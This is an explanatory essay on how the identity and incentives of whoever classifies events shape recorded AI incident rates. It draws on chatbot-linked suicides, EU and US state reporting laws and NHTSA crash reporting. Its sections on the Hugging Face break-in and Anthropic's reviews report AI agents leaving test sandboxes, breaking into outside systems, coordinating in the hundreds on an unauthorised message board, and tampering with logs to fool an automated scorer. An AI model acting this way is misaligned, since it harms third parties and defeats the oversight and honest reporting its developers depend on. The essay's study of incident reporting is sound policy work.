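# How the Identity and Incentives of the Classifier Shape Recorded AI Incident Rates

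## How an event becomes part of a recorded incident rate

An AI incident is an event in which, in somebody's judgement, an AI system caused or contributed to harm. An AI incident rate is the number of recorded incidents divided by a measure of how much people used the systems, such as millions of conversations or millions of miles driven. Regulators and insurers want these rates for the same reason they want crash rates for cars. An event is counted only after a person or program, called the classifier, decides that it was harmful, that it was serious enough to record, and that AI had a part in it.

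Developers run automated filters over conversations with their products and record the results internally. Users report what happened to them or to a relative. Journalists choose which of those stories to publish. Regulators apply legal definitions to the reports companies must send them. LLM judges, large language models instructed to label text, sort more records than any human staff could read.

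Most public counts come from three collections. Volunteers submit news articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors turn them into entries. In the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, language models sort clusters of news stories. The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository also takes submissions from the public. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD monitor, plus 5,312 "hazards" that could have led to harm. The two probably draw on much the same news, so most of the sixfold gap must come from how their entries are chosen.

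### From a death to a database entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six filters that an event must pass through to enter a public database: detection, attribution to AI, recording, disclosure, capture by the database, and fit with its scope. The death of Adam Raine illustrates all six because so much of the documentation is public. Raine, a 16-year-old in California, had confided in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT for months before he died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August.

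An event has to be noticed before it can be recorded, and in the case of a teenager who died by suicide, OpenAI had the earliest chance to notice. Its systems had marked 377 messages as self-harm content, Fortune (2025) reported in its account of the family's lawsuit. The complaint, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, alleges that the company could also have flagged messages for human review and chose not to. A company that detects such a case can repair its product and perhaps protect the user, but it also creates evidence against itself, such as the 377 flags that are now part of the wrongful-death case.

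Families have no such trade-off, but they often cannot see the conversation. Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025, at age 29. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that her parents learned she had been using ChatGPT as a therapist only months later, when her best friend asked to look at her laptop. Had the friend not asked, her death would not have been recorded as an AI incident.

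We can't assume that the software catches what relatives miss. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) found virtually no research on real-time detection inside deployed consumer chatbots, so the share of suicidal young users whom these systems recognise is unknown. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study from a different setting, failures of generative AI cloud services, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

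The parties' interests are plainest in attribution. The Raines are suing for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, and their case depends on ChatGPT having contributed to the death. OpenAI, which could owe damages, told the court that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT" and that the chatbot had directed Raine towards help more than 100 times, Claims Journal (2025) reported. Clinicians have less at stake, but they may never ask about a patient's use of AI. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* gives them questions to ask, and treats AI as one component of a patient's surroundings that may ease or worsen existing vulnerabilities, not as an independent cause. If that is right, the yes-or-no answer that a database needs is a simplification. A court may eventually settle the matter for legal purposes, but in July 2026 the judge was only beginning to plan the proceedings,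 and plaintiffs' lawyers expected about two dozen such suits to grow to 50 or more, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*.

A record also has to exist and survive. Mengesha and colleagues place this step after attribution, but with chatbots the record can come first. In both of these deaths, the log existed from the first message, and the families learned of the chatbot's role by reading it. Rottenberg's log ran to nearly 1,800 pages. A user can delete such a log, and the developer largely controls how long its own copy lasts. Sidhu and colleagues note that logging user data raises privacy concerns, since attackers can sometimes re-identify people even in pseudonymised data. A developer can therefore have a legitimate reason to keep less data, and doing so may also reduce its legal risk. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*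 (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that outsiders cannot analyse the records a developer keeps in-house.

Disclosure depends on whoever holds the record. Suing gave the Raines a chance to win damages and changes to the product, but it exposed their son's private life and their own. OpenAI objected that the complaint quoted selectively from the chats, and it filed the transcripts under seal, according to its post *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025). By December the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. Rottenberg's parents decided not to sue, and her mother, Laura Reiley, who is a journalist, told the story herself. A family with neither a lawyer nor access to the press will often leave no public record. Children are in the weakest position. All 1,331 child-related incidents behind *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) came through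 a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none included the child's own account.

Editors then have to add the story to a database. The AI Incident Database's editors created *Incident 1192* (2025) on the day the Raines sued, 137 days after their son died, but filed it under the date of his death. A count of April 2025 incidents would therefore have missed it in July but included it in September.

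Reporters and volunteers decide which events reach an incident database. A reporter gains more readers from a new, dramatic story than from the tenth of its kind. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, says that public attention pushes the AI Incident Database's count up as use grows, while routine use makes each incident less newsworthy. The paper suggests that underreporting dominates, but only as a suspicion. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with corporate disclosures, adds that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. The clinical literature also relies partly on the press. One of the reviews summarised in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* rests on 36 cases, all from media reports, so its agreement with a news-based database would confirm little.

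The last filter is the database's own definition of an incident. In the AI Incident Database, an incident is "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. Its editors could therefore enter Raine's death without deciding who was right, and they wrote "allegedly" or "reportedly" in nearly every line. The OECD's written definition is stricter, because the AI system must have directly or indirectly led to the harm, but a language model applies it. The explanation attached to the OECD's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025) notes that the lawsuit alleges a contribution. The next sentence treats that allegation as a finding, without any new evidence, and concludes that the system's use "has directly or indirectly led to" harm.

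The same death appears again in the OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026), an entry from eight months later that no longer uses the word "alleged". A third entry, *AI Chatbot ChatGPT Implicated in Two Tragic Deaths* (2025), combines an unnamed teenager's suicide, probably Raine's given the details, with an unrelated murder-suicide in Connecticut. Counting rows therefore gives one incident in the AI Incident Database and two or three in the OECD monitor. A database operator gains coverage by including an event but loses credibility if too many entries turn out not to belong. The language model has no stake in whether an event is included, though the people who write its instructions may.

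### What a raw count mixes together

Mengesha and colleagues argue that the biases at these filters multiply. If each of the six let through half of the events that reached it, one event in 64 would arrive in the database. A raw count, leaving aside duplicates and false entries, is therefore a product of three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that reach the record

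The count on the left is the numerator of an incident rate. The denominator is the amount of use, or exposure, meaning all the occasions on which the harm could have happened. Dividing the count by exposure removes one of the three factors but does not separate the other two, so even a correctly calculated rate can rise because people report more.

Santoro (2026) writes in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that a doubling of reported harms could mean that systems fail more often, that reporting or detection has improved, or that deployment has doubled. Exposure is easy to state for self-driving cars because companies and regulators can count miles. In a hospital, the denominator could be every output of a model, every decision in which a clinician responded to one, or every patient encounter with an AI system running. A single stay can produce hundreds of outputs, so the same harms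 would give very different rates depending on the denominator.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate the factors separately for chatbots and self-harm in the United States. They defined exposure as the number of conversations in which users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and harm as a reply that encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them, whether or not any injury followed. They started from estimates of weekly users and applied OpenAI's published figure that about 0.15% of its users in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They then applied estimates, also based on OpenAI's figures, of how often ChatGPT's replies were undesirable.

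| Chatbots and self-harm, United States (Mengesha and colleagues) | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases left in the OECD monitor after removing duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with an undesirable reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
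| Undesirable replies as a share of those conversations | 60% | 33% |

The estimated risk per conversation fell by almost half in a year while the total number of bad replies grew, although judging by raw entries, chatbots became six to ten times more dangerous. These findings are uncertain. After allowing for error in their inputs, Mengesha and colleagues gave 59% to the interpretation that use rose while harm per use fell, gave 10% to the interpretation that harm per use rose, and left the rest unclassifiable.

 

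The estimate also depends on OpenAI's decisions about which conversations showed suicidal intent and which replies were undesirable. Mengesha and colleagues extended OpenAI's figures to every other company's chatbot because they found no comparable data from the others. More generally, Zuromski and colleagues observe that chatbot companies can develop a product and then develop the metrics others will use to evaluate it.

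### Definition, error and interest

Two measures describe how well a classifier applies a given definition: sensitivity, the share of true cases it labels as cases, and specificity, the share of non-cases it labels as non-cases. Suppose a developer scans a million conversations, of which 1,000 contain the harm in question. A filter with 90% sensitivity finds 900 of them. If its specificity is 99%, it also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless conversations, which is 9,990. The log then shows 10,890 incidents, nearly eleven times the true number, even though the filter labelled about 99% of conversations correctly. When harm is rare, a small loss of specificity can inflate the count far more than missed cases reduce it. Databases built from news have very low sensitivity instead, because most harms never reach a reporter.

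Both measures assume an agreed definition, but often there is none. Two classifiers can each apply their own rules without error and still publish different rates, so more careful labelling will not close the gap. The AI Incident Database includes near harms, while the OECD separately classifies events that could plausibly have led to harm as hazards. Four million undesirable replies and three individual cases are both defensible answers to different questions about 2025. Sidhu and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes on the assumption that reasonable parties may classify the same incident differently.

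Honest errors are departures from the classifier's own rules, such as entering one death twice or missing a cry for help because the user expressed it indirectly. These errors don't necessarily cancel out. For example, a database that relies on English-language news will undercount harm in non-English-speaking countries every year, even though nobody intends it to.

Interest biases a label when the classifier's answer depends on what it stands to gain or lose. This is the hardest of the three to establish, because a single case almost never proves it. OpenAI and the Raines' lawyers each took the position that served their interests, but each may sincerely believe it. Interest can also affect the count before anyone labels an event. A company may prefer a narrow definition, or spend little on detection and so report few incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that counts in company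 disclosures vary with investment in detection, so a developer that looks harder for incidents can appear more dangerous than one that does not look.

To isolate the effect of a classifier's interests, researchers need to have different classifiers label the same cases using the same definition. Few such tests exist in AI. Mengesha and colleagues compared their language-model assessor with a human panel on two questions, and said the test was so small that its statistical significance was negligible.

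There is better evidence from deaths and workplace injuries. In the United States, coroners and medical examiners decide whether a death was natural, an accident, a suicide, a homicide or undetermined, and employers keep the official logs of injuries at work. In both systems, researchers have compared how different parties labeled the same cases. The parties also differ in ways that matter for AI. An employer that logs an injury worsens its own safety record, whereas a doctor treating the same worker has no such record to protect.

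## Legal thresholds and the regulators who apply them

Editors of a public database can accept any event they find credible. Regulators can force companies to report events, but only those that meet a legal threshold. Legislators set this threshold, and under the AI laws described here, the company whose product was involved applies it first. In July 2025, only China and the European Union had mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own laws.

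### What each rule counts

The OECD's definition of an AI incident is not legally binding and sets no minimum level of harm. It covers any event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD defines hazards separately.

The EU's AI Act uses similar wording but adds a test of severity. An incident is "serious" if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* raises the related problem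 of how to assess seriousness uniformly.

Two articles require providers to report incidents that meet this definition. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, explains that the reporting deadlines start once the provider knows of a potentially serious incident and has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The practical guide *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting* gives the outer limit as 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, or 10 days for a death and 2 for the most serious categories. Article 55 covers developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. It sets no number of days but requires them to report to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

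California's threshold is much higher. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "critical safety incident" is any of four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), or their modification or theft, resulting in death or injury;
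- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

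The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats these four triggers almost word for word. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and differs from California's law mainly in having a shorter deadline, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains.

| Rule | What counts | Who judges first | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
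| OECD definition | Any harm to which an AI system led | A language model, in the OECD's news monitor | None | Every entry |
| EU, Article 73 | Serious incidents, high-risk systems | The provider | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest categories | Reports go to national authorities |
| EU, Article 55 | Serious incidents, most powerful general-purpose models | The developer | "Without undue delay" | Reports go to the AI Office |
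| California, SB 53 | Four triggers | The developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Anonymised yearly totals from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same four triggers | The developer | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Anonymised yearly totals from 2028 |

Small differences in drafting can change the count. California's 15-day period runs from "discovering the critical safety incident", so a developer that has not yet decided whether an event qualifies could argue that the period has not begun. New York's period starts, at the latest, when the developer knows enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Members of the public can report to either state, but officials must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. Because the yearly totals cover reviewed incidents, an office that reviews more public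 reports could publish a higher total.

A federal rule could also break the series, because both states can let developers follow an equivalent federal rule instead of their own. New York would still receive copies of the reports, but California might not, so its count could fall to zero even if the number of incidents stayed the same. No such federal rule currently exists for AI developers. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report AI systems that break out of their test environments. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies signed a White House accord that commits them to controls and audits.

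### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task over many steps without supervision. The agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the main attack began on 8 July, and Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day.

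Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the news site Mission Local. This is hard to dispute for three of the four triggers, since nobody died or was injured and the damage was far from catastrophic.

The deception trigger is less clear. The statute excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI was measuring hacking skill, so its evaluation falls outside that exclusion, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as expressly excluding it. Some agents did tamper with the logs of their own actions, though mainly to fool the test's automated scorer, according to Forlini's account of the outside investigation. Even if that amounts to subverting OpenAI's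 monitoring, the state would also have to find that the episode demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", and SB 53 contains no method for measuring that. Another official might have reached a different answer, but only by stretching the text.

New York's law was not yet in force and would probably have led to the same result. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold that California, New York and Illinois share. The deadlines would have made no difference, because OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. Counting from 20 July, it would have had until 23 July to report in New York and until 4 August in California.

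OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, think the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta think the definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover the attack, because it caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it is not binding.

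A company that is unsure whether an incident meets the threshold has good reasons to report it anyway. According to act legal, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Failure to report can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. An EU count may therefore include events that a court would later find below the threshold. But reporting can also lead to further demands from regulators. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the AI Office judged the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Anthropic's models had entered three outside organisations while being tested.

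The Commission has not reached a decision. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. Bloomberg's sources think that the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission acts on that basis, it could fine OpenAI without deciding whether the break-in was a "serious incident", and the number of serious incidents would remain unsettled.

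### Zero, one or 700 incidents

The break-in adds zero incidents to California's count and one to the EU's, if OpenAI's single notification is counted as an incident. It is probably also one incident under the OECD's definition, since a series of events can form a single incident and the harm to Hugging Face need not be serious. The OECD's monitor could still create several entries from the news coverage, as it did for Adam Raine's death.

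Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR, a research institute, found about 700 agents in the attack, where earlier accounts had assumed one or two. OpenAI, which had allowed METR and another group, Redwood Research, to examine the agents' records, confirmed the number. The attack could also be counted in models or automated actions. KQED mentions three models, citing Bloomberg, and more than 17,000 automated actions.

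For most purposes, this is best counted as one incident. The 700 agents did not fail independently. They shared information, and many joined after others had found a way in, so counting 700 incidents would greatly exaggerate the evidence about how often such failures begin. The agent count also rose from one or two to 700 because investigators read more logs, while the number of break-ins at Hugging Face stayed the same. Incident counts based on the number of agents would vary with how thoroughly each case was investigated.

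The larger number should still be recorded as a measure of the incident's size. It could also be used to calculate a different rate, such as the share of agents that join an attack when they have the chance. METR found about 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board where they coordinated, and 700 is 58% of them. That rate covers only agents already in contact with the plotters, so it can't be applied to every agent OpenAI runs.

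Another option is to count incidents by victim. Car crashes are counted in a similar way, so a software fault that made 700 cars hit 700 other cars would produce 700 crashes. Anthropic's case, which Constantin treats as one incident, would then count as three. OpenAI's might also count as more than one, since Forlini mentions that the agents breached several other services along the way.

Both state laws apply their thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion to harm from a "single incident", but neither defines the term. Suppose that agents running the same model attacked 30 hospitals in a week and seriously injured two patients in each. The attacks would reach the catastrophic threshold if counted as one incident with 60 casualties, but not if counted as 30 separate incidents, although some of those might still qualify through the loss-of-control trigger. A developer that wants a low count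 would prefer to merge events, while one that wants to stay below the catastrophic threshold would prefer to split them. A regulator should therefore define what counts as one incident before either situation arises.

### How a change of rule moves a count

Car crash reports provide a longer record of what happens when a regulator changes its threshold. Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has ordered named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human stays fully engaged.

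NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) leaves companies less discretion than the AI laws do. A crash can qualify if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the impact, whether or not the system caused the crash. The company's duty to report begins when it receives an allegation from any source, including a lawsuit or a news story, even if it has not verified the allegation. Under Article 73, an AI provider can first consider whether its system was a likely cause.

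The third amendment took effect on 16 June 2025 and narrowed the order in several ways. The details of the earlier rule below come from Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023), a law firm's summary, and NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), which explains the changes.

| | Before 16 June 2025 | Since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage, automated driving | Any amount | Over $1,000, or any amount if the car was the only vehicle involved or struck something |
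| Pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users | Involvement, including an allegation that they contributed to the crash | A vehicle must have struck them |
| Crash involving several reporting companies | Each company reports | One reports, unless others have different information |
| Month without crashes | Company files a report anyway | No report |
| Shortest deadline | One day | Five days |

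A crash in which the only serious consequence is that a vehicle needs towing now requires a report only if the car had an automated driving system, rather than just Level 2 assistance.

If another driver scraped a stationary robotaxi and did $800 of damage, the operator had to report the crash in May 2025 but not in July. If the robotaxi had backed into a post and done the same damage, the operator would have had to report it in both months. NHTSA wanted to filter out crashes in which another vehicle hits a stationary car, but it acknowledges that automation can contribute to them. When a car brakes for no reason and is hit from behind, the crash may now go unrecorded if the damage is minor. The dollar limit also gives companies a new decision to make, because they estimate the damage.

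The rule's effect on the total number of reported crashes is hard to see because NHTSA's explanation doesn't give crash counts from before and after the change. The agency expects about 5,425 reports of automated-driving crashes and 3,704 of Level 2 crashes a year under the new rule, allowing for growing use of Level 2 systems. It estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319. This 39% fall doesn't measure how many crashes will no longer be reported, because much of it comes from dropping empty monthly reports, duplicates and routine updates.

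NHTSA's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, keeps reports from before and after the amendment in separate files. Joining them into one series would mix the effect of the rule change with changes in safety and in the amount of driving. It is safer to count only the crashes that both versions of the order cover, such as those with a death, a trip to hospital or an airbag deployment, and to combine duplicates using the identifier NHTSA assigns to each incident. NHTSA warns that the identifier is sometimes missing or wrong. Even a consistent series would not give crashes per mile, because the order does not require companies to report mileage.

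### What regulators stand to gain or lose

Regulators have interests of their own, such as limiting their workload, though they do not profit from a low incident count as a company might. NHTSA has found that reports of minor damage are less likely to lead to action than those it still collects, and dropping them lets it concentrate on severe crashes. It also needs approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget for the paperwork it imposes on companies, so it must justify every extra category of report. In May 2026 it was seeking that approval for another three years.

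Concern over jurisdiction can instead lead a regulator to keep its reporting requirements broad. The Trump administration's framework for automated vehicles aims to replace what NHTSA calls an "onerous patchwork" of state laws, and the agency cites this aim as a reason to keep federal requirements comprehensive. If NHTSA collected too little data, states would have a stronger case for collecting their own. The agency also plans to make the order a permanent regulation, which could change the threshold again.

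The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, and the break-ins are an early test of how far those powers reach. The AI Office's authority would grow under a broad reading of the Act and could shrink if a case failed. New York will charge large developers for the cost of running its new office. This gives the office less budgetary reason to ignore reports, but also makes it depend on money from the companies it oversees.

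Political pressure shaped California's threshold before any official applied it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill in 2024 after eight members of Congress from California objected to it, and signed SB 53 a year later. Mission Local reports that OpenAI's leadership opposed the first bill but has called for SB 53 to be strengthened since the attack. The emergency office declared the Hugging Face break-in unreportable, and the wording of SB 53 explains that answer better than the office's interests do. The office is part of the governor's administration and might be expected to protect his law, but its answer exposed the law's biggest gap and embarrassed him.

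### Whether near misses should count

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief that Zaheed Kara published in September 2026, recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The public learned of that year's break-ins by AI agents from companies' own announcements, the breached firms, independent researchers and government evaluators, and Kara infers from this that existing reporting rules have important gaps. The brief also calls for independent investigations of serious cases and for trials of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

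A statistical argument supports this view. When a threshold requires deaths or a billion dollars of damage, the count will be zero in almost every year, and nobody can tell from a zero whether the year was safe or lucky. California's first yearly total could be zero even though agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all entered outside systems in 2026, because SB 53 covered none of those cases. Near misses happen more often, so a change in their rate would be visible sooner, ideally before anyone is hurt.

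Officials have defended narrower rules. A spokesperson for California's emergency office told Mission Local that the purpose of SB 53 was never to have AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. NHTSA rejected a proposal to collect near misses and successful automated interventions because of the extra burden. Near misses are also harder to define than crashes, which involve a physical impact. An AI agent's single failed attempt to access a restricted system might qualify, and so might every blocked command in a test that generates millions of them.

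The more serious problem for incident rates is that recorded near misses depend even more than recorded harms on how hard a company looks, because developers run some evaluations specifically to provoke dangerous behaviour. If regulators or journalists ranked companies by their near-miss reports, each company would have a reason to test less.

That is a good reason to count near misses separately from actual harms, but a weak reason not to collect them. Regulators could publish them in their own category, as the OECD does with hazards, and require each developer to state how many tests it ran and what they were designed to provoke. To limit the work, developers could report less serious events in batches, as NHTSA's monthly deadline for minor crashes allows, and send urgent reports only when someone outside the company was harmed. The Hugging Face break-in would require an urgent report because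 the agents broke into another company's systems. It counts as a near miss only under laws whose thresholds start at death, injury or catastrophe.

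## Counts kept by AI developers and manufacturers

Legislators have good reason to let the company classify incidents first. A chatbot's developer has the conversation records, knows how many people use the product, and employs engineers who can investigate why it gave a particular reply. A journalist may know of a few terrible cases but not how many similar conversations ended well.

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. It found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the real systems of outside organisations, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed. Without a search of the developer's logs, these break-ins would probably never have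 entered any count.

Anyone else who holds the logs has the same advantage. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found a separate incident that month because it was running the test itself. For ordinary public use, though, usually only the developer has a full record.

### What pushes a company's count down or up

A company that publishes an incident creates evidence against itself and invites comparison with competitors that publish nothing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that governments clarify liability and set up an anonymised database for voluntary reports, similar to the one NASA runs for aviation. It also recommends mandatory disclosure of severe incidents.

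Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can be liable for misleading statements in their filings, which is another reason their lawyers may prefer a general warning to a specific admission. But a general warning can also mislead investors if it describes a harm as hypothetical after it has happened.

Other pressures raise the count. Companies may report doubtful cases because they fear fines or want to look candid, particularly after a competitor's disclosure. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement and published all three incidents on 30 July, although the earliest dated from April. Disclosures can therefore cluster even when the incidents were spread over time.

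Better detection can raise a count while harm is falling. Suppose a chatbot causes 1,000 harms in one year and its developer detects 30% of them, so it records 300. The next year the developer halves the harms to 500 but detects 80% of them, so it records 400, a third more than before. To tell the two effects apart, the developer would have to run the new detector over the old chat logs, which it can do only if it kept them.

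Anthropic's count rose from three incidents to four because its first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, the institute that examined the Hugging Face attack, and found a fourth incident, which had occurred in January. METR's investigation thus improved Anthropic's count before METR had classified anything.

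Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others "of similar or worse severity".

That result is reassuring, but less than the size of the search suggests. A search that catches only half of all such incidents would still catch four out of four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also decided what counted as similar severity, so the total is weak evidence about less severe intrusions.

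Some company disclosures present case studies and are not meant as counts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious users whom the company detected and stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the cases, and nobody could calculate a rate of misuse from them because they exclude operations that escaped detection.

### OpenAI's figures on suicidal conversations

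Mengesha and colleagues took their figure of 0.15% of weekly users from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, two months after Adam Raine's parents sued the company. With 800 million weekly users, that is roughly 1.2 million people, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT to Better Respond to Mental Health Crises*. In the same publication as the estimate, OpenAI reported that it had made undesirable replies 65–80% less common across several mental-health topics.

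OpenAI defined the cases in guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe the features of sensitive conversations and of good and bad replies. Outside experts reviewed its definitions. The post summarises the taxonomies but does not print them, so a reader could not use it to repeat the measurement on another chatbot.

Two of the published figures use different definitions. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. heise's *ChatGPT*, an article on a German technology site, misreported the 0.15% of users as 0.15% of conversations. If each user had ten conversations a week, and each affected user discussed suicide in only one, the share of conversations would be 0.015%.

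OpenAI acknowledges that finding a useful share of the true cases means accepting some false alarms, and that small changes in method can greatly alter the result. The post doesn't give the system's sensitivity or specificity. If the system wrongly flagged one in 2,000 unaffected users, false alarms would make up a third of the 0.15%, unless OpenAI corrected for them.

The company then graded ChatGPT's replies in three ways.

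| Replies about suicide and self-harm | Earlier model used for comparison | Result for the new GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Recent real conversations | GPT-5 as released on 15 August 2025 | Estimated 65% fewer undesirable replies |
| 630 replies in difficult conversations, graded by clinicians | GPT-4o | 52% fewer undesirable replies |
| More than 1,000 difficult test conversations, graded automatically | Previous GPT-5 | 91% acceptable, up from 77% |

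The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two tests compared it with an earlier GPT-5, so the results do not form one series. heise called the reason for the switch unclear. Still, all three methods suggest improvement. In the automated test, unacceptable replies fell from 23% to 9%, a relative drop of about 61%, which is close to the estimate from real conversations.

Psychiatrists and psychologists from OpenAI's network graded more than 1,800 replies across all the topics, and agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. Two people labelling replies by tossing coins would agree about half the time, so the clinicians' agreement is well below what a precise count requires. Their disagreements matter less for comparing the two models if the clinicians did not know which model had written each reply, because the disagreements should then affect both models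 about equally. OpenAI did not state in its post whether it hid the models' names.

To estimate that harm per conversation fell from 60% to 33%, Mengesha and colleagues converted OpenAI's grades into three rates of undesirable replies: about 60% from January 2024 to July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of 2025. The whole improvement comes from the last five months of 2025, when OpenAI had introduced GPT-5 and graded its replies. They also applied the 0.15% from October 2025 to both years, so the estimated growth in suicidal conversations comes entirely from growth in users.

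The true number of undesirable replies in 2025 could be far lower than 4 million, because the rates behind that total come from conversations that OpenAI selected as likely to provoke bad replies. The company warns that such error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The downward trend is more credible. The rate in the selected conversations fell from 20% to 8%, a 60% reduction, and OpenAI estimated a 65% reduction from real conversations. But both figures rely on OpenAI's definition of a bad reply, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

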